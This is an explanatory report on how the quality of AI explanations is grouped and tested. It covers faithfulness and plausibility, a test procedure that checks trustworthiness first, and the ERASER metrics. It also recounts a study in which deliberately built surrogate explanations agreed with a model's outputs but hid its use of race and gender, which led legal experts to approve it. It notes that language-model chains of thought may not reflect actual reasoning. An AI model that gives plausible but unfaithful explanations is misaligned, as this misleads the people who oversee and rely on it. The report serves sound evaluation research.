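# Trustworthiness and comprehensibility as two groups of explanation quality properties, and how each is tested

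## What it means for an explanation to be trustworthy and to be comprehensible

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI models understandable to people. It is needed because nobody can read the reason for a decision off a neural network's weights, the thousands, and today often billions, of learned numbers it uses to compute its output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some part of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms that people can understand. An explanation therefore has to match the model and be usable by a person, and it can fail at either.

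*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a problem with training models to estimate how likely a patient with pneumonia is to die. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals had given them faster and closer care, so a model can learn that asthma protects people. Suppose a hospital's model rates a man as low risk because he has asthma, and his doctor wants to know why. The explanation "low risk, because he is young and his blood pressure is normal" would be easy to understand but false, since the model based its rating on the asthma. A printout of the model's many thousands of weights would be accurate, but the doctor couldn't use it. With either explanation, the doctor wouldn't learn that the rating depended on asthma and might send home a patient in danger.

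Beckh, Müller and Rüping (2022), in *A Quantitative Human-Grounded Evaluation Process for Explainable Machine Learning*, sorted the known quality properties of explanations into two groups, trustworthiness and comprehensibility. Trustworthiness covers all properties that measure how far explanations reflect the model's true behavior. Comprehensibility covers all properties that measure how fully and how efficiently users can reach their goals with the explanation. They also call the groups "user independent" and "user dependent", because a tester can check trustworthiness without asking users.

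### Forms of explanation

An explanation's form affects what a tester can measure. Nauta and colleagues distinguish fourteen forms. The most common in the papers they reviewed is feature attribution, which gives each feature (one unit of the input, such as a word or a patient's age) a number for its importance. In Camburu's example, a model predicts four stars out of five for the review "The movie was very good." The attribution might give "good" a weight of 3 and "very" a weight of 1. These weights add up to the predicted four stars, which only some attribution methods guarantee.

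A rationale selects the words "very" and "good" without giving their numbers. It is quicker to read, but it doesn't show that "good" counted for three times as much. A heatmap shows an attribution as color, usually laid over an image, so that the brightest regions have the highest importance scores. Some researchers also call colored text a heatmap.

Explanations can also be sentences. Camburu collected about 570,000 human-written explanations to train models that write their own. One explains that "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park" because a woman is a person and walking in the park implies being there. Large language models now write such text on request, either to justify an answer or as a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call both self-explanations.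 They doubt that such text is introspection, because the model writes it by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it produced the answer.

### The nine properties

Beckh and colleagues give nine example properties, six for trustworthiness and three for comprehensibility, and say the list is not exhaustive. They also give a test sentence from a restaurant review: "The food was delicious and the price somewhat fair." A model might rate this review as positive, and an explanation might highlight some of its words.

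| Group | Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation represents what drives the model's output | "Delicious" lights up, and the model did rely on "delicious" |
| Trustworthiness | Completeness | How much of the model's behavior the explanation covers | "Fair" also raised the score, so it lights up too |
| Trustworthiness | Consistency | Whether the method gives the same result on repeated runs and for equivalent implementations of a model | A second run highlights the same words |
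| Trustworthiness | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | With "tasty" in place of "delicious" and the same rating, "tasty" lights up |
| Trustworthiness | Contrastivity | Whether the explanation answers "why not?" or "what if?" | With "bland" in place of "delicious", the rating would be negative |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence | Whether the explanation includes probability information | "Positive, with a probability of 90 percent" |
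| Comprehensibility | Compactness | The size of the explanation | Two highlighted words instead of seven |
| Comprehensibility | Usability | How far the explanation makes users satisfied and effective | An editor finds wrongly rated reviews faster with the highlights |
| Comprehensibility | Plausibility | How convincing the explanation is to a person | Readers would also have picked "delicious" |

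Faithfulness and completeness are easy to confuse. Nauta and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness", compare it to "nothing but the truth" in the courtroom oath, and completeness to "the whole truth". *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) compares the two properties to precision and recall, two standard measures for classifiers. Precision would be the share of listed causes that the model used, and recall the share of used causes that the explanation lists. An explanation that highlights only "delicious" can therefore be faithful but incomplete. The doctor's printout is fully complete because it leaves nothing out.

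For continuity, Nauta and colleagues require similar inputs to have similar explanations only when the model's responses are also nearly the same. If changing one word flips the rating, the explanation should change too. Consistency is hard to achieve for any method that samples at random, and Beckh and colleagues accept that not every property applies to every method.

The compactness of an explanation depends on the user as well as on countable features such as the number of highlighted words. Beckh and colleagues tie compactness to working memory, which holds only a few "chunks" at a time. A chunk might be a single word in a text or all the pixels of one object in an image. Experienced users can process more information than beginners, so twelve findings on a scan may be compact for a radiologist but too many for the patient.

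The two groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Nauta and colleagues sort twelve properties under content, presentation and user, and they put confidence under presentation, next to compactness. They also note that people are bad at estimating probabilities, so a correct percentage may not help anyone. Contrastivity is also hard to place in just one group. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites one user study in which poor contrastivity led to poor understanding, and another in which contrastivity was associated with usefulness. The division is most accurate as a distinction between properties that can be tested without users and those that can't. Users may still care about the first six properties.

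### Two names that invite misreading

For Beckh and colleagues, comprehensibility includes usability as well as ease of reading. Their measures of usability are how long people take over a task and how often they succeed, with and without the explanation. A doctor may understand every word of an explanation and still be no better at deciding whether the patient can go home. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar point about "actionability". They note that an explanation can track the model's decision process and still be too technical, or too far from the user's task, to support a decision. The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In their example, medical terminology convinces a layperson, but a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it.

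Trustworthiness is a relation between an explanation and a model, while trust is a state of the user, and either can exist without the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, name aircraft collision avoidance as a system that people trust without any explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to studies in which people often found a language model's self-explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong, which may make errors harder to catch. Beckh and colleagues leave the question of whether explanations that pass their tests lead to appropriate trust to later research.

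### Why approval cannot show faithfulness

The two groups reflect an older distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to stop conflating them. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

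They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. To confirm that an explanation matches the model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and then would not need the explanation. People instead compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason. In the pneumonia case, any doctor would reject the faithful explanation, "Low risk, because he has asthma," as absurd but accept the false one about age and blood pressure. Nauta and colleagues add that a strange explanation can come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and that people cannot tell which by looking at the explanation.

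An explanation can help people make better decisions without containing any truth about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the silly ones, so they do better at their task, even though every highlight is a false claim about which words mattered to the model. Their better performance shows only that the explanations were more plausible when the model was correct.

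Prediction tests compare an explanation with the model's behavior more directly. In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other AI models as the predictors and found that self-explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the models with the best self-explanations, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This is decent evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model will behave, but weaker evidence about its internal process, because a stated reason that only correlates with the real one would also improve predictions.

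Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This turns a lack of continuity into evidence of unfaithfulness.
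- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This justifies perturbation tests, in which the tester deletes the supposedly important words and checks whether the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse all of these, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none holds for large language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a missing comma can change the answer. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after the tester removes every word that expresses one, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged output can also be a sign that the explanation named the wrong words. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that the explanations scoring best on one faithfulness measure may score worst on another. *Enhancing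 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be strictly faithful. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

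### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how much they involve people, and most later work uses their terms. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the system. For example, doctors use a diagnostic system to diagnose a disease, and researchers count errors found or decisions improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations by human experts as a baseline. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive.

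Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. One example is forward simulation. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. A third method is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that this comparison can measure only plausibility.

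Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a formal stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, though it can also be used when a method is immature or a human experiment would be unethical. Validation matters most for comprehensibility, since a short explanation is only presumed to be usable. For trustworthiness, computation avoids a possible bias in user studies. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues warn that such studies favor simple explanations close to what people expect over methods that reflect the model better.

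In practice, researchers tested explanations much less strictly than the theory required. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. They found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence (a few examples that looked reasonable), and one in five evaluated the method with users. Beckh and colleagues wrote their proposal in response to such figures. They want the trustworthiness tests to come first, so that a false explanation cannot pass because users prefer it.

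## A test procedure that checks trustworthiness before comprehensibility

Under the procedure of Beckh and colleagues, an engineer has to show that explanations match the model before testing them on users, and has to show it again after every change to the explanations. Suppose a restaurant website uses a model to rate reviews as positive or negative, and an editor corrects the wrong ratings. An engineer who wants to explain the ratings to the editor would go through these steps:

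1. Interview the editor about what she wants to accomplish and what she needs to know. She may want to see which words led the model to a wrong rating. Design guidelines for comparable systems can supplement the interview.
2. Turn her answers into a catalogue of requirements, for instance that the explanation must point to single words and that she can take it in within seconds.
3. Choose an explanation method that meets the requirements, such as a feature attribution shown as highlighted words, and build it.
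4. Run the user-independent checks that apply to this method. The engineer might delete the highlighted words to see whether the rating changes, or run the method twice and compare the highlights. If the explanations misrepresent the model, return to step 3 and choose another method.
5. Run the user-dependent checks, with a user study or a computed measure. If the editor can't cope with the explanations, return to step 2 and revise the requirements.
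6. After any revision that alters the explanations, repeat step 4 before going back to step 5.

Beckh and colleagues ran no experiment for this position paper, so they offer no evidence that explanations developed this way are better than others. They also leave most of the testing to the engineer's judgment. For step 4 they point to two software libraries, Captum and Quantus, that include ready-made measures, though their impression is that few people use such measures yet. They set no pass marks, so two engineers could run the same checks on the same method and disagree about whether it had passed.

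Step 6 is needed because improving one group of properties can weaken the other. In the sentence "The food was delicious and the price somewhat fair," the method might highlight "delicious" and "fair". If the editor finds two highlights per sentence too many, the engineer can drop "fair". The explanation is then more compact but less complete, and only a second round of user-independent checks would show how much less.

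### Reasons for the order

Beckh and colleagues' first reason is that users may prefer a false explanation. They cite a 2021 study by Mohseni, Block and Ragan, which measured how much explanations overlapped with human-made ones and found biases in people's ratings. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) had already described a benchmark of this kind, for which people annotated images and texts.

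However, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which users' trust differed significantly with the fidelity and robustness of the explanations. People's reactions may therefore carry some information about faithfulness. The argument for checking trustworthiness first still holds, because it only requires those reactions to be unreliable. If they sometimes favor a false explanation, an engineer who tests on users first can't tell when that has happened.

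The other reason is that checking trustworthiness first helps show whether a strange explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed method. Say the method highlights "the" in many positive reviews. If the method has passed its trustworthiness checks, the model probably does rely on "the", and the engineer should look for a fault in the model. Beckh and colleagues make the stronger claim that once an explanation is trustworthy, a plausibility check reveals something only about the model. An engineer who checked comprehensibility first might discard a sound method for correctly showing a flaw in the model.

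This inference depends on the checks in step 4, some of which are weak. One common check is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanations change. Nauta and colleagues note that an explanation that stays the same can't be correct, but one that changes may still be wrong. So an engineer who sees "the" highlighted after such a check has reason to suspect the model but can't be certain that it is at fault.

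### The slider

Instead of dropping "fair", the engineer could add a slider that sets how many words the editor sees at once. Beckh and colleagues use this example to show that the slider doesn't avoid the trade-off, even though all the information remains available.

Suppose the editor believes that the model judges restaurants by their food alone. With the slider at one word, she sees "delicious". At two words, "fair" also appears, which suggests that the model considers price too. She leaves the slider at one word because that version makes more sense to her. It seems to confirm her false belief, although "delicious" did matter to the model and nobody hid "fair" from her. The full explanation could have passed every check in step 4, but her beliefs depend on the shorter version, which she chose because it seemed plausible.

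As a possible remedy, Beckh and colleagues suggest telling users how their choices affect trustworthiness. For example, the website might show that the visible words account for only part of the rating. They expect compromises between trustworthiness and comprehensibility to be unavoidable in practice, but ask whether any are justifiable. They think trustworthiness may be nonnegotiable when someone uses explanations to certify a model or settle a legal dispute, and warn that relaxing it invites manipulation where one party has something to hide.

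Although these researchers worry about letting users adjust the granularity of an explanation, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) recommends it, because one explanation cannot suit people with different backgrounds. Both concerns are reasonable, but the slider is still a thought experiment, because neither paper tested whether people with such a control end up with worse beliefs about the model.

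### Properties near the dividing line

The procedure needs each property to belong to step 4 or step 5, and for several properties this is hard to decide.

Compactness belongs partly to both groups, since a program can count the highlighted words but only users can show how many are too many. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines compactness by the mental effort an explanation demands, but finds that the formulas in the literature all measure some notion of size. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* uses two separate properties, the size of the explanation and the cognitive load on the user. This seems better, since the engineer could then record the size in step 4 and find the right size in step 5.

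Contrastivity has a similar split. An automatic test can confirm that a method gives different explanations for "positive" and "negative", but not which contrast the reader cares about. Sokol and Flach give the example of a bank customer. Having fewer active loans or being a different age might each have changed the model's decision, but the customer would rather hear about the loans because they can't change their age.

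The difficulty in testing confidence is determining what the number refers to. Nauta and colleagues distinguish the model's confidence in its prediction from the likelihood that the explanation is true. If the model computes a probability of 90 percent and the explanation gives 90 percent, the explanation reports the model's confidence accurately, even if the model is badly overconfident. An engineer can check this without users. Step 5 tests whether the editor makes better corrections when she sees the number.

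Plausibility is the most doubtful case, because it may not be a virtue. The faithful explanation in the pneumonia case was absurd, and even for a sound model, more plausibility isn't always better. Sokol and Flach want explanations to be coherent with users' beliefs, since people tend to ignore what contradicts them, but also novel, since there is little point in telling users what they already know. The 2023 framework places plausibility, coherence and novelty on one scale, where users dismiss very surprising information and lose interest in information that adds nothing.

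The plausibility tests that Beckh and colleagues propose are hard to separate from tests of trustworthiness. One checks that replacing an adjective with a synonym leaves the attribution unchanged, which is very nearly a test of continuity, a property they count as user-independent. Their other example, that words like "the" should not appear in an explanation, would penalize a faithful explanation of a model that does rely on "the". They acknowledge this limit and ask engineers to investigate such mismatches before blaming the explanation method.

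The disputed status of plausibility matters because researchers have tested it often. Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 introduced a method and tested exactly one of the twelve properties quantitatively. That property was often coherence, their name for plausibility.

### Other ways to group the properties

Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, adopt a division into fidelity and interpretability, similar to the one by Beckh and colleagues. Sokol and Flach use five dimensions: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Subhash and colleagues looked only at properties with a mathematical formula and found that almost all fell into four families: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. The table shows where each grouping puts eight of the nine properties. A dash means that the grouping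 has no separate place for the property.

| Property | Beckh and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Sokol and Flach | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Trustworthiness | Content | Fidelity | Usability | Fidelity |
| Completeness | Trustworthiness | Content | Fidelity | Usability | – |
| Consistency | Trustworthiness | Content | – | Safety | – |
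| Continuity | Trustworthiness | Content | – | Safety | Robustness |
| Contrastivity | Trustworthiness | Content | – | – | – |
| Confidence | Trustworthiness | Presentation | – | Safety | – |
| Compactness | Comprehensibility | Presentation | Interpretability | Usability | Compactness |
| Plausibility | Comprehensibility | User | – | Usability | – |

Sokol and Flach's grouping differs most from that of Beckh and colleagues in where it places faithfulness and completeness. Sokol and Flach list both under usability, together with brevity and coherence. They sort properties by whom they matter to, and a false explanation matters a great deal to the person who receives it. Beckh and colleagues sort properties by who has to take part in the test. The two groupings are compatible, but only the second yields an order of testing.

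Some apparent disagreements are only about words. Sokol and Flach call an explanation method "stable" if it gives the same result for the same input and "consistent" if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, which this report calls continuity. They use "completeness" to mean how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. Zhou and colleagues call roughly the same quality "broadness" and count it toward interpretability, because people tend to prefer explanations that apply widely. An engineer who takes a checklist from one paper and the measures from another could easily test the wrong property.

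Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups. It has no counterpart among the nine properties. A method might be faithful for reviews in standard English but much less faithful for reviews in dialect, and a good average score in step 4 would not show this difference. Checking homogeneity requires no users, so an engineer could add it to step 4.

### The case for putting outcomes first

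One objection to testing trustworthiness before comprehensibility is that people want explanations in order to do something, such as correct a rating or decide whether to use a model. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps them do that, and faithfulness matters only to the extent that it contributes. Subhash and colleagues don't call their properties "metrics" because they reserve that word for the final measure, how well an explanation helps users perform their task.

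The objection is strongest when it concerns which errors count. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list on which every item is right, because acting on a wrong item would waste effort. The scientist has time for a long list and can use her own knowledge to discard wrong items, but if an item is missing, she might miss a discovery. An explanation that is good enough for one would fail the other. According to Sokol and Flach, Kulesza and colleagues advised preferring completeness when it conflicts with soundness (another name for faithfulness). Eiband and colleagues replied that this depends on the application. An engineer can't settle such a conflict, or say how much faithfulness is enough, without studying what people do with explanations. And since every explanation simplifies, a strict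 step 4 could reject one that would have helped.

Beckh and colleagues partly answer this in step 1, where the engineer asks users about their goals before choosing any checks. But what users think they need doesn't show how much inaccuracy their decisions can tolerate.

There are also practical arguments for testing trustworthiness first. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning that small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people. Sokol and Flach, like Subhash and colleagues, recommend checking properties before running user studies, partly to avoid wasted studies. This is a weaker claim than that of Beckh and colleagues, who hold that an explanation that fails step 4 should never reach users. If the checks serve only to avoid wasted studies, a good result with users can outweigh a failed check.

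Sokol and Flach also cite research in which merely presenting an explanation made people more likely to believe it. A user study can therefore produce a good result even when the explanation's content did not contribute to it.

The order of the tests would matter little if faithful explanations reliably led to better decisions. The 2023 framework notes that there is little evidence on how the properties relate to usefulness in real situations, and lists many supposed relations as hypotheses for future studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* used that framework's 30 properties to classify studies. For quantitative studies, it recorded a relation between two properties only if they correlated significantly. Beckh and colleagues' two groups of properties seem to have been used less. No later study appears to have run their whole procedure or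 compared it with the reverse order.

### Explanations that matched the model's outputs and misled experts

An experiment published before the procedure bears on both views. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied surrogate explanations, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. They measured fidelity as one minus the expected error of the imitation E relative to the model B:

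fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

If each disagreement between E and B counts as an error of 1 and each agreement as 0, fidelity is the share of cases in which they give the same output.

They proved that an explanation can score 100 percent on this measure and still mislead. For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data, and users consider x₁ a proper basis for the decision but x₂ an improper one. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ is at least zero, while the explanation outputs 1 whenever x₁ is at least zero. They agree on every case, but the explanation names a feature the model never uses and omits the only one it does use. Real features are rarely identical, but the same problem arises whenever other features predict the improper one well, as zip code does for race.

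To test this on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students saw the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and said which ones a model should and shouldn't use. They clearly wanted race and gender excluded, and they most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two desired features, and made correct predictions for 83.3 percent of defendants in the test data. They wrote it as a set of if-then rules to show to some of the participants.

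Next they generated three rule-based explanations of this model. Their algorithm searched for simple rules that agreed with the model's outputs, and they could set it to exclude some features and favor others. In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
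|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Absent | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended on which features the explanation mentioned, and the students' written reasons confirmed this. Fidelity can't explain the differences, because it was almost the same for all three explanations. The researchers had even warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The exact percentages mean little with 41 people in four groups, and participants were answering a yes-or-no question about an imaginary deployment, not making a decision in court. But the gap between 9 and 88 percent is too large to dismiss.

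This result shows that the procedure of Beckh and colleagues depends on what the engineer measures in step 4. If the engineer measures only agreement with the model's outputs, all three explanations pass. Users then prefer explanation 3 in step 5, so the procedure ends up selecting the explanation that hides the most. This is a realistic danger because Nauta and colleagues found that researchers most often tested agreement with outputs and coherence, and explanation 3 does well on both.

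Treating this kind of agreement as faithfulness is a mistake. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) separates external fidelity, which compares predictions, from internal fidelity, which compares how the two models reach them. Nauta and colleagues likewise count agreement with outputs as a form of completeness, not correctness. A better check for step 4 would be to change only a defendant's recorded race. Some of the model's decisions would change, but explanation 3 would predict no change. Another option is to try the explanation method on a model whose rules are known, as they were here, and compare those rules with the ones in the explanation.

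The experiment also shows a problem with putting outcomes first. If the outcome is user trust or satisfaction, explanation 3 easily does best. It does badly if the outcome is a correct decision about deploying the model, which a careful defender of outcome tests would say is the right one to measure. But Lakkaraju and Bastani could apply this standard only because they had built the model and could show its rules to a comparison group. Someone who needs an explanation to judge a model usually has no such rules to consult. Outcomes are a better guide when people can learn the right answer some other way, as when the editor rereads a review and sees that its rating was wrong. For judging whether a model is fit to use, the experiment supports checking the explanation against the model first, provided that the check covers more than the model's outputs.

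Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same model. A user could ask it, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust the model, though six people are too few for a firm conclusion. Unlike the slider, which only let users choose how much of one explanation to read, the tool let them ask about the feature they were worried about.

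## Highlighted words in a text classifier, tested for faithfulness and for agreement with people

When the engineer in the restaurant example drops "fair" from the highlights, measuring how much the explanation loses requires a formula. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, a shared set of data and scoring rules for comparing methods. It proposed two formulas for measuring this loss, along with scores for how well the same highlights agree with those people choose. Scoring each set of highlights both ways can show where faithfulness and plausibility conflict.

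### Seven datasets with human highlights

DeYoung and colleagues assembled the benchmark from seven existing datasets. Each item has a text, the correct answer and a human rationale, meaning the words or sentences a person marked as support for that answer. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well annotators agreed on what to mark, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

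| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens (roughly words) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Rate a review as positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
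| MultiRC | Judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another | 16 | 0.74 |

The annotators explained the correct answer rather than any model's output, and what they marked depended on their instructions. In the original movie data, they marked roughly 7 to 9 percent of the text, which was enough to justify the rating but often left out further evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence, and those people marked 19 percent. For the clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals, who needed 31 minutes per article on average. Each article was read by only one professional, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators.

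### Scoring agreement with people

The benchmark measures plausibility with three scores for the overlap between the words a person marks and the words the method highlights. In the restaurant review, a person might mark "food was delicious" while the method highlights only "delicious", so the two share one word.

- **Token F1** combines precision and recall over single words. The one highlighted word is among the three marked words, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.
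- **Intersection over union (IOU)** divides the number of words in both passages by the number in either, here 1/3. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only above 0.5, so "delicious" counts as a miss. They then compute an F1 score from the matches.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for methods that give every word a score. It is high when the words that people marked are near the top of the method's ranking.

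In this example, a sensible highlight can score badly merely because the person marked a longer phrase. Some datasets also restricted what people could mark. In e-SNLI, for sentence pairs labeled neutral, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. A method that highlighted a word in the first sentence would lose points even if the model had relied on that word.

### Scoring faithfulness

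To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues compare the model's output on the full text with its output on parts of the text. Let x be the text, R the highlighted words, and s the model's score on a given input for the class it predicted from the full text.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means that the highlighted words alone almost preserve that confidence.

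Suppose a model's score for "positive" starts at 0.5. In "The food was delicious and the price somewhat fair", "delicious" adds 0.3, "fair" adds 0.1 and the other words add nothing, so the full sentence scores 0.9. If the engineer highlights both words, removing them lowers the score to 0.5 and keeping only them leaves it at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0. If the engineer highlights only "delicious", removing it lowers the score to 0.6 and keeping only it gives 0.8, so comprehensiveness falls to 0.3 and sufficiency rises to 0.1. The more compact explanation is worse by 0.1 on both measures.

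These formulas ignore how much importance the explanation gives each word. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses those numbers. An attribution implies a prediction about what will happen to the score when the input changes. If the change is a deletion, the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. Infidelity is the average squared gap between prediction and observation:

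infidelity = average of (predicted fall − observed fall)²

Two words matter in the review, "delicious" and "fair", and a test can delete either one or both. The table compares an attribution that gives 0.3 to "delicious" and 0.1 to "fair" with one that gives 0 to "fair". Lower scores are better.

| Deleted | Observed fall | Predicted by (0.3, 0.1) | Predicted by (0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
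| "fair" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first attribution has an infidelity of 0. The other is off by 0.1 in two of the three cases, so its infidelity is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.0067.

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

All three measures agree in this example because each word contributes independently. They can disagree when words overlap in meaning. Suppose three words in a review matter. Words a and b, such as "delicious" and "tasty", add 0.3 whether one or both appear, and word c adds 0.1. With the same starting score of 0.5, the full text again gets 0.9.

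The editor wants a single highlighted word. If the engineer highlights a, keeping only that word gives 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.1. Removing it changes nothing because b is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0. If the engineer highlights c, keeping only that word gives 0.6 and removing it gives 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.3 and comprehensiveness is 0.1. Word a is therefore better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and word c is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Highlighting all three words would give the best possible result on both measures, so the conflict arises only because the editor wants a shorter highlight.

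Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which deletions the engineer tries. If she deletes one word at a time, the attribution (0, 0, 0.1) has an infidelity of 0, since deleting a or b alone has no effect. Yet it gives no credit to the two words that together raise the score most. The attribution (0.15, 0.15, 0.1), which splits the credit between a and b, has an infidelity of 0.015. If she tries all seven possible deletions, the split attribution does better, with an infidelity of about 0.013 against 0.026. No attribution can reach 0 over all seven, because the weights of a and b would each have to be 0 and also add up to 0.3.

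Yeh and colleagues proved a more general version of this dependence, showing that several established attribution methods each get the best possible infidelity score for a particular kind of change to the input. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature, is the best explanation for very small changes to one feature. If the change is instead to remove one feature at a time, the best explanation comes from a method that does the same removals. An engineer's choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best.

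Another remedy is to change the form of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that score pairs of words to show their joint influence on the output, which scores for single words can't show. Such a method could show that a and b matter as a pair, but the editor would have more to read.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They built a model with four features and three explanations of the same output, and each measure ranked a different one as the most faithful. Removing a feature never raised this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on odd behavior such as a positive word making a review look worse.

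They argue that none of these measures is simply mistaken, because a highlight can mean different things. It can mean that the model's output depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests. On this view, the engineer has to decide what the editor will take a highlight to mean before choosing a measure. Shanklin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to legal notices. This view seems right for the example, since someone who knows all the facts about a, b and c still can't say which single word is the faithful highlight. But it also means that the editor learns little from being told a highlight is "faithful" unless the measure is named.

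### What the benchmark found in 2019

DeYoung and colleagues tested two kinds of system. In the first, one part selects some of the text and another makes the prediction from that selection alone. The researchers treated these selections as faithful by construction and scored only their agreement with people. One such system, designed by Lei and colleagues in 2016, could learn with or without human rationales. On movie reviews, training with them raised one measure of overlap with human rationales, the IOU score, from 0.012 to 0.124, but lowered another, token F1, from 0.322 to 0.285. The system's score for classifying the reviews barely changed, from 0.920 to 0.914. Whether the highlights became more like people's therefore depended on the overlap measure, and neither measure showed whether the model had become more accurate.

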